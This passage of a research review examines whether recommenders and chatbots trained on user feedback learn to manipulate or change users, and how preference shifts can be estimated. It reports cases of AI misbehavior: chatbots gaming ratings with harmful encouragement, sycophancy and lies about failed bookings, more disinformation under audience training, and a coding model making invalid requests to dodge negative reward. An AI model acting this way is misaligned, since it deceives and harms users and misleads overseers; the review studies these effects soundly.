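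Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings, where the conversations that passed the filter were mostly harmless but the chatbot trained on them still became harmful. Williams and colleagues attribute this to borderline conversations. The filter removes the worst replies, but training favors the highest-rated of the rest, which may be the ones that came closest to being removed. A chatbot that learns from these can then produce replies that the filter would have removed.

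### Competing for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded language models for winning over an audience instead of pleasing one user. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. This simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not check their claims against the source.

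One method trained the model to produce messages like the one most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the reasons audience members gave. El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, compare the messages with their sources and flag harmful content. The table gives their results for text feedback with two small models, Qwen and Llama.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
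|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Most of the other changes were much smaller. The Llama model's misrepresentation in sales, for example, rose by 14 percent, or only about three more pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

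Win rates and deception also did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation. The main comparison is with the untrained models, so it doesn't separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of further training in general.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from the Llama model trained with text feedback and one from its untrained version. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), people said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The trained model's advantage with simulated customers therefore held with real people, but this doesn't show that false claims caused it.

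### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. They trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the heart reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. If the starting rate was one in a thousand, the larger increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

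The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its scores for helpfulness and safety both fell when Han and colleagues added the reward for hearts, although they describe the method as maintaining both. The predictor also tended to give lower scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, because users seldom reward them. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a goodbye can get one without making the conversation more useful.

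Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, found that its model was gaming its reward without pleasing users. Cursor trained the model on live responses from users but discarded examples in which the model's request to run a command or read a file was invalid. The model began making invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid requests as failures.

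The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said that changes to memory and training data may also have contributed. It did not report testing the ratings alone, so the case is weaker evidence about their effect than a controlled experiment would be.

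Rare targeting is hard to detect because it affects few users, but the change that OpenAI's pre-release checks failed to catch affected users generally. In a small live test, users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favorable numbers. Because the reward and the live test both measured approval, a more agreeable model looked better.

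### Do real ratings favor harmful replies?

Real users might reward a bad reply because they enjoy agreement, because its harms come later, or because they can't see what the chatbot did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for related patterns that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted views of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

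In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the assumption that some real ratings would reward harmful replies. But people who submit ratings may differ from other users, and the study did not train a chatbot on the ratings. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, a lower rate than the one user in 50 that Williams and colleagues tested. Vulnerable users also will not necessarily reward harmful advice.

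Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from human ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that preference-based training often increases it, and reports that a bias toward agreement in the reward predicts which way a model's behavior changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined successive versions of models whose whole training process is public, and found that sycophancy arises mainly in the earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and imitate example answers. Both could be right if the earlier stages produce the tendency and a biased reward strengthens it. This disagreement doesn't affect the experiment by Williams and colleagues, because it compares the same model before and after training on ratings.

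### Whether any user changed

Most of these studies measured what the chatbot wrote or how people rated it, and none measured whether users' preferences had changed.

| Study | What it measured | What this can show |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | Harmful encouragement or agreement | Exploiting an existing weakness |
| Williams and colleagues, booking | Lies about a failed booking and attempts to discourage booking | Gaming the rating |
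| Williams and colleagues, advice | Whether the simulated user took a harmful action | Influence on a decision |
| El and Zou | Audience choices and harmful content | Gaming the audience's choice |
| Han and colleagues | Hearts, helpfulness and safety scores, and tone | Gaming the rating |
| OpenAI | Ratings and preferences in a live test | Users' existing liking for an agreeable model |
| Sharma and colleagues | Potential for harm and users' ratings | Approval of potentially harmful replies |

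The advice setting comes closest to user tampering. The simulated user is undecided at first, and a language model estimates from the conversation how likely the user is to take the harmful action. Users who take it enjoy the experience and rate the chatbot's next reply more highly. Part of the reward for the first reply so depends on how that reply affects the user, and the trained chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful choice. But the designers decided in advance that the user would enjoy the experience, and they call this setup unrealistic. The setting also models a single decision, such as whether to try online bingo, rather than a lasting change in the user's taste for gambling.

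Williams and colleagues make the same distinction, calling what they observed "feedback gaming" and reserving "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in users' preferences or values. They also tried training over as many as 10 steps, which would give gradual influence more time to increase reward. Harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their method was too weak at optimizing over that many steps. The result is therefore only weak evidence that better methods wouldn't increase harmful behavior.

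Companies may have reasons to lengthen the horizon. OpenAI's first public explanation of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could discourage flattery that people later regret. But if OpenAI did this by training on later ratings, a reply could also earn credit for changing what the user would later approve of. Training on immediate ratings leaves that incentive hidden.

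## Whether exploiting influence requires a model of the user

The learners described so far differ widely in how much information they contain about how people change, which a recommender might seem to need in order to gain clicks by changing its users. One policy was a single adjustable number, another was a table of scores, and the chatbots had learned from a large body of human writing before anyone trained them on ratings. What a policy contains affects how it will behave with people unlike those in its training, and whether it could find untried ways of influencing them.

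### Three things a policy might contain

In the earlier two-item example, the user clicks A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4, which rises to 0.8 if the user saw B the day before. Three different kinds of recommender could show this user B on both days.

The first follows a fixed rule of showing B. The second keeps a record of each user, from which it can estimate the user's current state, and has a learned score for every combination of record and item. B has the highest score both for a new user and for a user who has seen B once. The third predicts how different recommendations would change the user. It stores the effect of each item on the probability that the user clicks B, which rises to 0.8 after seeing B and stays at 0.4 after seeing A, and it compares the four possible plans before choosing.

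All three earn an expected 1.2 clicks, and an observer who saw only these two days could not tell them apart. If B stopped affecting people, all three would go on showing it at first. The first two would need new training to learn that A had become the better choice, but correcting one stored prediction would be enough to switch the third to A.

Krueger and colleagues' definition of a pursued incentive and Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of user tampering would each apply equally to all three, because both concern behavior and its causes, not what the policy stores. An engineer who finds no model of the users in a recommender therefore can't conclude that it isn't exploiting its influence over them. Finding a model wouldn't show that the recommender exploits it either, since a myopic recommender could contain accurate forecasts of its users' future tastes and never act on them.

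### What each known case needed

The reinforcement learning unit test is the clearest case of exploitation without a model. Its policy is a single number, which can't hold separate predictions about what follows each action. The delayed benefit of cooperating affects the policy only through selection by population-based training (PBT). PBT doesn't store information about this benefit either. It ranks learners by score, and would copy the same ones if their scores were higher for some other reason.

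Each recommender in the news simulation was a network that predicted a reader's next click from the reader's type, so in one sense it contained a model of the reader. But it predicted clicks under the reader's present interests and did not forecast what the reader would like after another hundred articles on the same topic. To the extent that PBT favored networks that changed their readers, selection again linked today's recommendation to later accuracy.

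Evans and Kasirzadeh's Q-learning recommender needed more than a fixed rule, because it treated left-wing, right-wing and centrist users differently. Of the six counts in its record, the clicks indicate the user's type, and the number of opposing articles already shown indicates how far the user has probably moved. For each record and source, the table stores the expected reward over the rest of the episode, but no prediction of what the user will be like next.

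This design helps explain why the policy carried over to user types absent from training. The table classifies users only by their counts. A new user who clicks half of all left-wing articles and hardly anything else soon has counts that a strong-left training user could also have had, so the recommender looks up the same entries. The transfer is therefore not evidence that the recommender had learned a general model of how people polarize.

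When a designer trains a policy inside a learned simulator of users, as Carroll and colleagues do, the simulator explicitly predicts how users will change. These predictions affect the policy only through simulated responses and rewards. After training, the designer can delete the simulator and deploy the policy alone, which may then need only a record of the user and a rule for responding to that record. A system that runs the simulator before each recommendation, by contrast, still uses the predictions to choose what to recommend.

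Chatbots are harder to classify. A language model has learned enough from human writing to describe how a gambler might respond to weeks of encouragement, but it may or may not use that knowledge when it writes a manipulative reply. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot needed only a very crude estimate of which users were vulnerable. It must have learned from the ratings that users who like red would reward harmful encouragement, because general knowledge of people does not include this link. General knowledge probably did help it write the replies, for example by choosing reassurance that would appeal to someone with a particular habit. Neither identifying vulnerable users nor writing the replies required predicting how a user would change, because the immediate rating was enough to reinforce the behavior. The setting in which users decided whether to try something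 harmful is less clear. Predicting the user's decision would have been useful there, but training could also have reinforced persuasive replies without such a prediction.

### What a value table reveals

A table of values doesn't list predictions about users, but it is sometimes possible to work them out from it. For a record s and a recommendation a, the table holds Q(s, a), the expected total reward from showing a now and the highest-valued items afterward. If the values are exact, they satisfy the Bellman equation:

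Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every record s′ that could come next. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of that record, r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the highest value in the table for record s′. The probabilities are the only part of the equation that describes the user's behavior.

Suppose an investigator has the whole table and knows that each click earns one point. Then only the probabilities in the equation are unknown. If m records could come next, there are m − 1 unknowns, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but the table provides only one equation. The equations for other records and recommendations don't help, because each has its own unknown probabilities. With three or more possible next records, the table usually fits many different accounts of the user.

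Suppose a user can skip an item, click it, or click it and subscribe to its channel. Ignoring discounting, the values might be as follows.

| Outcome | Reward now | Value of next record | Total | Probability, first account | Probability, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Click | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Click and subscribe | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 |

Two accounts of user behavior both give Q(s, a) = 3. In the first, half of users click and nobody subscribes. In the second, a quarter of users subscribe and the rest ignore the item. A recommender that uses a table of Q-values makes the same choice in either case, so it doesn't need information that distinguishes them. If the action is a slate of ten items, from which the user picks one or none, the Q-value gives only one equation for ten unknown probabilities.

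Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender is an exception, because each recommendation can lead to only two records, one with an extra click and one without. One equation is enough to find one unknown:

P(click) = [Q(s, a) − γV(no click)] / [1 + γV(click) − γV(no click)]

At the thirtieth and last recommendation, no future value remains, so each entry in the table is an estimated click probability. An investigator could also recover the effect of an opposing article from the table. Suppose a user is already identifiable from the record as strong-left and has seen no right-wing articles. With two recommendations left, the entry for a left-wing article is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The entry for a right-wing article is 0.1 + 0.422 = 0.522, because seeing it raises the chance of a later left-wing click by 5.5 percent on average, from 0.4 to 0.422. The investigator could read this rise directly from the last-step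 entries.

When the record leaves the user's type uncertain, the user's response to a right-wing article gives information about that type, which changes the estimated chance of a left-wing click even if the user has not changed. This effect cancels out when the investigator averages the estimates over the two possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. If preferences were fixed, the average estimate after the right-wing article would equal the estimate before it, so any difference between the two measures influence.

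In practice the calculation would be approximate, because Q-learning produces estimates, which are poor for records that rarely occurred in training. The six counts also leave out the order of events. A click on a left-wing article leaves the same record whether it came before or after the user saw opposing articles, although the two cases are different evidence about the user.

So this table implicitly contains much of the information needed to predict how the simulated users change, but the recommender never computes that prediction. It looks up three values for the current record and chooses the highest.

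A policy without its values reveals even less, because it only shows which choice training favored. In the two-item example, let x be the probability that the user clicks B on the second day after seeing it on the first. Showing B twice is best whenever 0.4 + x exceeds 1. If the optimal policy shows B twice, an investigator who knows the other click rates can infer only that x is at least 0.6. With the value of showing B on the first day, the investigator could calculate x exactly.

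### The argument that capable agents must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a different kind of learner, an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, must have learned a world model, meaning an approximation of its environment's transition probabilities. They contrast this result with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behavior can arise without explicit internal representations.

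The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the current state. A goal is to reach certain states immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length is called its depth. A goal can also be to complete either of two sequences. The agent receives the goal and the history so far as input.

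The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with P = 0.4 and an agent that always achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error in estimating P is at most 0.24 at a depth of 10, 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate reveals P to within about 0.02 if it can maintain that level at a depth of 10,000.

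The proof extracts these probabilities by offering the agent a series of choices. In a recommender, one such probability might be the chance that showing an item once moves a user from state s to state s′. The investigator asks the agent to show the item 100 times, returning the user to state s before each showing. The agent can commit either to producing the change at most r times or to producing it more than r times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.4, the median number of successes is 40. A perfect agent commits to "more than r" when r is below 40 and to "at most r" when r is 40 or higher, so its switching point reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

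Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered accurate transition probabilities on average, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Myopic agents are a proven exception. An agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach in the next step even though we can't derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from its policy. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

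The result concerns what information a policy contains. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem, on agents that adapt to changed environments, leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. The recommender's value table is a simple illustration of the difference between containing information and using it, since an investigator can use the table to calculate predictions that the recommender itself never calculates.

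Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to many kinds of system, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. If every policy counts, the one-parameter policy has a model too, and the question becomes trivial. Richens and colleagues reject this loose standard, criticizing an older result, the good regulator theorem, for treating a policy as a model of its environment even when it takes the same action in every state. A unit-test policy that always cooperates also takes the same action in every state.

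### Whether a recommender meets the conditions

A recommender that maximizes total clicks does not meet the theorem's main condition. It has one objective and no input for specifying another, so an investigator cannot pose the series of choices the proof depends on. Richens and colleagues say that determining the environment fully requires knowing the optimal policy for multiple goals. The proof needs only about n well-chosen goals of depth n, which is still many more than the recommender's single goal.

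The Bellman equation helps explain why the number of goals matters. A second reward function, such as one point per subscription, would have its own table of values, giving a second equation for the same unknown probabilities. In the example with three outcomes, this equation could show which account of the user was correct. The more outcomes a recommendation can have, the more reward functions an investigator would need.

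The simulated users violate two other conditions. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, a user's chance of clicking articles from their own side can rise but never fall, so a polarized user cannot return to an earlier state. The recommender also never observes preferences directly.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent observes everything and always acts deterministically. The extended theorem requires δ to be below ½. Oddly, it implies that an optimal agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals still refer to the true states, which the agent may reach without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

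A recommender's reward normally depends on observations such as clicks and ratings. So even a recommender that could pursue many goals defined by observations might need to predict only how users' recorded behavior would change, not how their preferences would. But clicks carry some information about preferences, and Cifuentes leaves open how much of the hidden world an investigator could recover in such a case. The proof also sets no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can succeed by acting at random until the right states come up. Cifuentes notes that penalizing delay might make the theorem false, and recommenders face such a penalty whenever a session is short or the discount factor is below 1.

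A chatbot that follows instructions comes closer to meeting the conditions, since a user or company can give it a new goal in words. If it could reliably achieve long sequences of goals about a person's state of mind, the theorem would suggest that its policy contains accurate predictions of how that person changes. The experiments with simulated users fall far short of testing this. Most of their conversations lasted one or two turns, and the only reward was for a high rating, so they are close to the myopic exception.

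### Competence in some places only

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the theorem requires more than real agents can do. They prove that an imperfect policy that chooses its action from the current state and goal alone will exceed any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently long goal. They propose examining one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. Where the agent performs well on these goals, its behavior determines the transition probability to within an error bound with two terms, one proportional to 1/n and one that depends on the failure rate. In one comparison at a depth of 100, their error bound was 0.67 percent, compared with 5.31 percent under the original theorem.

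Behavior is much less informative when a policy performs badly on a set of goals. Lu and colleagues show that one can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would count as competent. For instance, a recommender that shows A on both days would be optimal if x were below 0.6. Its behavior cannot show whether it makes a wrong prediction, plans badly with a correct one, or makes no predictions at all.

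This suggests that a recommender could contain accurate information about the few changes in users that its clicks depend on and be wrong about everything else. For example, it might predict well how casual football viewers become regular ones but have no useful information about how viewers lose interest in news.

Lu and colleagues' experiments offer limited support for this picture. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably collected a key and opened a door when the researchers placed them at transitions that had passed the check. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiments test whether the method can recover a model known to exist. The check also requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. A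 simulator can supply one, but neither is usually available for a change in a real person's preferences.

### Tests that could separate the cases

The three kinds of policy can behave identically with the training users, so telling them apart requires changing something else while keeping the policy fixed. The table shows the expected results for simple versions of each kind.

| What the policy has | Blank the user's record | Change how users respond and supply evidence of the change | Give it a new goal |
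|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response rule | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Record and learned values | It treats everyone as a new user | It keeps its old strategy | It keeps its old strategy |
| Record and predictions of change | It plans for an average user | It revises its strategy | It makes a new plan |

A researcher could run the second test in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation by switching off the polarization rule and using the existing table on the same users. The recommender would probably still show a left-wing user a series of right-wing articles, because its values come from users who became more polarized. By showing seven such articles to a strong-left user, it would lose about 2.1 expected clicks and gain nothing in return. This test would show how far the strategy depends on stored values. To find out whether the influence on users caused the strategy,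 the researcher could *retrain* the recommender without the rule, as the definition of tampering requires.

Persistence alone would not prove that a policy makes no predictions, because a planner with an outdated model would persist too. The system therefore has to receive evidence of the change, and the amount it needs before adjusting can help distinguish a planner from a learned table of values. A planner could adjust after a few responses corrected its prediction, whereas a table that continued to learn would have to revise the values of many records, one visit at a time. However, a policy trained on users who change in many different ways might also adjust quickly, because it might have learned to recognize the kind of user from early responses and apply a ready-made strategy.

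Another test of whether a recommender has a model of the user is to give it a new goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible on centrist articles, or having the user's tastes end up where they started. The value table for total clicks doesn't show how to achieve either goal. An investigator could extract the click probabilities from the table and calculate a new plan, but the recommender can't. If the system accepts instructions, the new goals would have to be unlike those in its training, because it might have learned a separate strategy for each of those.

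Changing the users is a more demanding test than changing the goal. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with the earlier one on changed environments to conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Suppose that interest in a topic and time spent on a platform rise together. A recommender can plan for either one if it can predict how likely each combination is, even without knowing which causes the other. If the platform then limits everyone to an hour a day, the recommender needs to know which causes the other to predict whether interest will fall. A recommender could therefore handle new goals well and still fail when its users begin to respond differently.

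Researchers can also train a second, simpler model, called a probe, to read the user's state from a network's internal activity. They can then alter that activity and see whether the recommendations change as if the user had changed. This method can detect knowledge that behavioral tests miss because the system plans poorly. But Richens and colleagues caution that supervised methods leave some doubt about whether the information is in the network or in the probe. Finding the user's current state also doesn't show that the network predicts how the user will change.

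A researcher could describe the change in words to a chatbot trained to earn high ratings over many conversations, using notes on two users that differ in one sentence. According to the first note, encouragement makes the user abandon the service within a week. According to the second, honest advice does. A chatbot that follows a learned rule for vulnerable users should treat both alike. If it withholds encouragement from the first user and honest advice from the second, it is probably using a prediction of how each will respond. The test needs both notes because withholding encouragement from the first user alone could reflect earlier safety training.

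## Estimating preference shifts before deployment

A company can forecast how a recommender will change its users even if the recommender makes no such forecast itself. Carroll and colleagues propose training a neural network on past records as a separate model of users, then testing each new policy on that model before real people see the policy. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a short precursor, presents this as an alternative to keeping recommenders myopic, because myopic ones can also shift preferences in undesirable ways.

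### From choices to preferences

The records contain slates and choices but not preferences, so the network can't learn by comparing its estimates with correct answers. Carroll and colleagues train it to predict choices instead.

1. A transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, reads a user's slates and choices so far. It outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, which is a probability distribution over the possibilities.
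2. A choice model, a formula that the researchers supply, turns this belief and the next slate into a probability for each item.
3. Training compares these probabilities with the user's actual choice and adjusts the transformer to make that choice more probable.

The choice model is the conditional logit, a standard formula in economics:

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) × e^(β x·u)

Here P(s = x) is the share of slate s made up of items of type x, and x·u is the value of such an item to a user with preferences u. The number β measures how consistently the user picks the more valuable items. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

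In the tests, preferences and items are both points on a circle, and x·u is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Suppose half of a slate matches the user's preferences exactly and the other half lies at a right angle to them. The user then picks a matching item with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent, when β = 1, and with probability 98 percent when β = 4.

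A second example shows how the transformer can infer preferences from choices. Suppose a user's preferences lie at either 80° or 170°, and the slate contains equal numbers of items at each. With β = 1, a user at 80° picks an 80° item with probability 0.73, and a user at 170° does so with probability 0.27. If 64 percent of users with this history pick an 80° item, the best-fitting belief gives 80° a probability of about 0.80, since 0.80 × 0.73 + 0.20 × 0.27 is about 0.64.

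Other beliefs would fit equally well. For example, if all these users had preferences at 101°, 64 percent of them would also pick the 80° item. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not identify the correct belief, although they found that this caused no problems in their experiments. Varying the slates helps distinguish such beliefs. If the slate offered 80° and its opposite, 260°, about 81 percent of the mixed group would pick 80°, compared with 87 percent of users at 101°.

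The inferred preferences also depend on the assumed choice model. A researcher who wrongly set β to 2 would conclude from the same 64 percent that the probability of 80° was only 0.68. Carroll and colleagues think some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, because otherwise the network would have to learn both how preferences change and how they produce choices from the choices alone.

### Simulating a new policy

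To forecast the effect of a new policy, the simulation starts from a user's real history. The transformer estimates the user's next preferences, the new policy picks a slate, and the simulation samples the user's choice from the predicted probabilities. It adds the slate and choice to the history, then repeats for as many steps as the forecast requires. Averaging over many runs gives the preferences the policy is expected to induce.

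This forecast starts with users whom earlier recommenders have already influenced. If their tastes have become extreme, the new policy may look harmless because it changes them little further. Carroll and colleagues therefore train additional networks to estimate a user's initial preferences and how those preferences would have developed under a different policy from the start. The networks recover the initial preferences but not everything else that may affect how a user changes, such as what the user expected to find on the platform.

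### The test environment

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew but did not give to the transformer.

The records covered 10,000 users for 10 interactions each, with 7,500 users for training and 2,500 for testing. In half of the records, the recommender chose slates concentrated around random points on the circle. In the other half, it showed a concentrated slate 20 percent of the time and otherwise a uniform slate, which had equal amounts of every type of content.

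Users' initial preferences were near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. How randomly they chose depended on their preferences. β, which is higher when users choose less randomly, had a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from users who choose less randomly. In the example above, where half the slate matched the user's preferences, raising β from 1 to 4 would raise the average value of the chosen item from 0.73 to 0.98. Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave the recommender this incentive to shift users' preferences.

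The rule for how users' preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users tend to adopt preferences that they expect future slates to satisfy, though they also give weight to their current ones. They overestimate how common the most frequent content will be, because their expectations are proportional to the cube of each type's share. If two thirds of a slate is one type and one third is another, a user expects future slates to be eight ninths the first type and one ninth the second. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences by making some content seem scarce.

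In this environment, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences toward 270°. A myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect, whereas preferences drifted toward 80° under a random recommender.

### Accuracy

Carroll and colleagues compared the transformer with exact inference, which computes the best possible estimate from the same records using the true rules for how users change. On the test records, the transformer predicted users' next preferences and choices about as well as exact inference did.

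It also did about as well when the researchers gave it a choice model with the wrong values of β, though larger errors in β made its estimates worse. Larger errors also made its predictions of choices worse, so a company can check those predictions against real data and use the results to improve its choice model.

The random recommender tested whether the method works for a policy absent from the records. The simulated average shift looked similar to the average shift among 1,000 of the users themselves. This was a fairly easy test, because the random recommender always shows the uniform slate, and one of the recommenders in the records showed it 80 percent of the time. If each slate was drawn independently, about one in nine of that recommender's records contained ten uniform slates in a row, exactly as under the random recommender. The method did somewhat worse at estimating how particular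 users would have developed under the random recommender.

Recommenders trained for long-run engagement are a harder test. Carroll and colleagues trained one directly on the simulated users and another on the transformer's model of them. For each recommender, they added up the value of the items users chose over a run, once under each of three sets of preferences.

| Recommender trained on | Preferences used to value the items | Exact value | Estimated value |
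|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated users | Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| The simulated users | Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| The simulated users | Those they would have had under a random recommender | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| The learned model | Users' current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 |
| The learned model | Their initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 |
| The learned model | Those they would have had under a random recommender | −1.83 | 1.48 |

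For the recommender trained on the simulated users, the method underestimated engagement by a quarter and overestimated how closely the chosen items matched users' initial preferences. For both recommenders, the estimated comparison with random recommendations had the wrong sign. A designer relying on these estimates would have thought that the items still suited the preferences users would otherwise have developed, when on balance they did not. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates still correctly ranked both recommenders below versions penalized for shifting preferences. In this test, the method was better at ranking policies than at measuring how much each one shifted users' preferences.

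### What real logs leave out

The method requires data on what each user saw and chose, in the right order. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app, had daily records of the ranked lists generated for each user. These didn't show whether the user had seen a given item, or whether a recommendation came before or after a click on the same day. Users could also find articles in several places in the app. However, the app asked users about their interests when they joined and let them revise their answers later. Such answers could be used to check estimated preferences without relying on clicks.

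Missing records can make a recommender appear to have influence that it lacks. Suppose a platform shows football videos to people who have searched for football, but its logs omit the searches. The people shown these videos will choose football more often afterward than other users, even if the videos didn't change anyone's preferences. A model trained on the logs could wrongly predict that showing football videos creates an interest in football. This couldn't happen in the tests by Carroll and colleagues, because the records included all the user information that the old recommenders used.

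Stable differences between people can also look like change. If half of a platform's users click on sports with probability 0.8 every day and the other half with probability 0.2, then 68 percent of those who clicked yesterday will click today, compared with 32 percent of those who didn't, even though nobody's taste has changed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes separating stable differences from change as a long-standing problem in research on demand. Its model can simulate how engagement would change if Netflix removed a particular title. It can't do this for titles new to the platform, because it learns a title's characteristics from viewers' choices. It also simulates what people watch, which is easier to check than how their preferences change.

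Even a real change in behavior may reflect the discovery of an existing taste. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people often need experience to discover what they value, and that how well they learn this depends on which things they experience together. Under Carroll and colleagues' model, such a discovery would count as a preference shift.

### Policies unlike those in the logs

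Forecasts become less reliable when a new policy produces histories unlike any in the records. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many policies, which would make such gaps less common. Their own logs were varied but probably contained little sustained pressure in one direction. In the half with only concentrated slates, if each slate was drawn independently, the chance that all ten in a record would be centered within 30° of 270° is about one in 13 million. A recommender trained to move users toward 270° could produce such a sequence routinely. This may be why the estimates in the table understated how much these recommenders changed their users.

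Logs can also lack any information about some preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a platform with a mistaken estimate of how much a group of users likes a category of content. The platform recommends the category according to this estimate, and in the extreme case its ordinary feedback contains no information about what the group prefers. For instance, a platform that rarely shows gardening videos to people who would enjoy them may never learn that they would. Temporarily recommending more of these videos can supply the missing evidence. But gardening clicks could later rise because the platform's estimate has improved, even if people's preferences have stayed the same.

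A company could instead try the new policy on a small share of its users. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains why the result may differ from the effect of full deployment. During the trial, a mixture of the old and new policies affects users, items and creators, and when the new policy serves only a small share of users, the comparison often favors the old one. Creators, for example, have little reason to make new kinds of video for 1 percent of the audience. A small trial could therefore miss any preference shift that depends on creators changing what they produce.

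### Users who steer their feeds

In the choice model, a choice depends only on the slate and the user's current preferences. But people who know that a recommender learns from them may choose partly to influence what it shows them next.

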